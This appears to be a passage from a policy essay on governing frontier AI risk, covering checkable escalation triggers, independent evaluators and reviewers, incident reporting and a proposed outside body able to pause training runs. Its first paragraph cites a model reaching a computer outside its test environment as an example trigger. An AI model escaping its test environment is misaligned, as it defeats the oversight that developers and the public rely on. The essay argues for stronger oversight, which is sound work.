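To navigate the risks of AI, people need triggers that outsiders can check. "Could replace a world-leading specialist" is a poor trigger, because testers may argue for months about whether a model has reached it. "Reached a computer outside the test environment" is much better. Where a trigger has to be vague, the plan can state what happens in case of doubt. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI's staff are expected to stop when they can't clear an alert. A company could also agree to apply any looser definition only to future models, so that it can't raise a threshold just as a model is about to cross it.

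Navigation also needs monitors who don't depend on the company. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic's written rules for outside reviewers are stronger, since reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. In February, however, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the European duty to report incidents has important limitations, and mentions two other incidents, from May and June 2026, that came to light only later.

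Monitors achieve little if nobody has to listen to them. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days but doesn't let them delay a model. An outside body could have that power without the sweeping authority that critics of a halt fear. A legislature could let it suspend a single training run or release for a limited time, only after a published trigger is met, and with a right of appeal. This would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to governments that bypass normal lawmaking. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build up their ability to oversee AI while its effects are still deeply uncertain, since some government oversight will be needed anyway.

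Finally, the people who would bear the harm need a say in choosing the triggers. Gandhi and colleagues want representative bodies to help develop and test their framework. For a model with new hacking abilities, these bodies could include hospitals, schools and power companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider poorly defended. A hospital's engineers may know little about training a model, but they know how long they need to repair their own software, and a company planning a staged release can only learn that by asking them.
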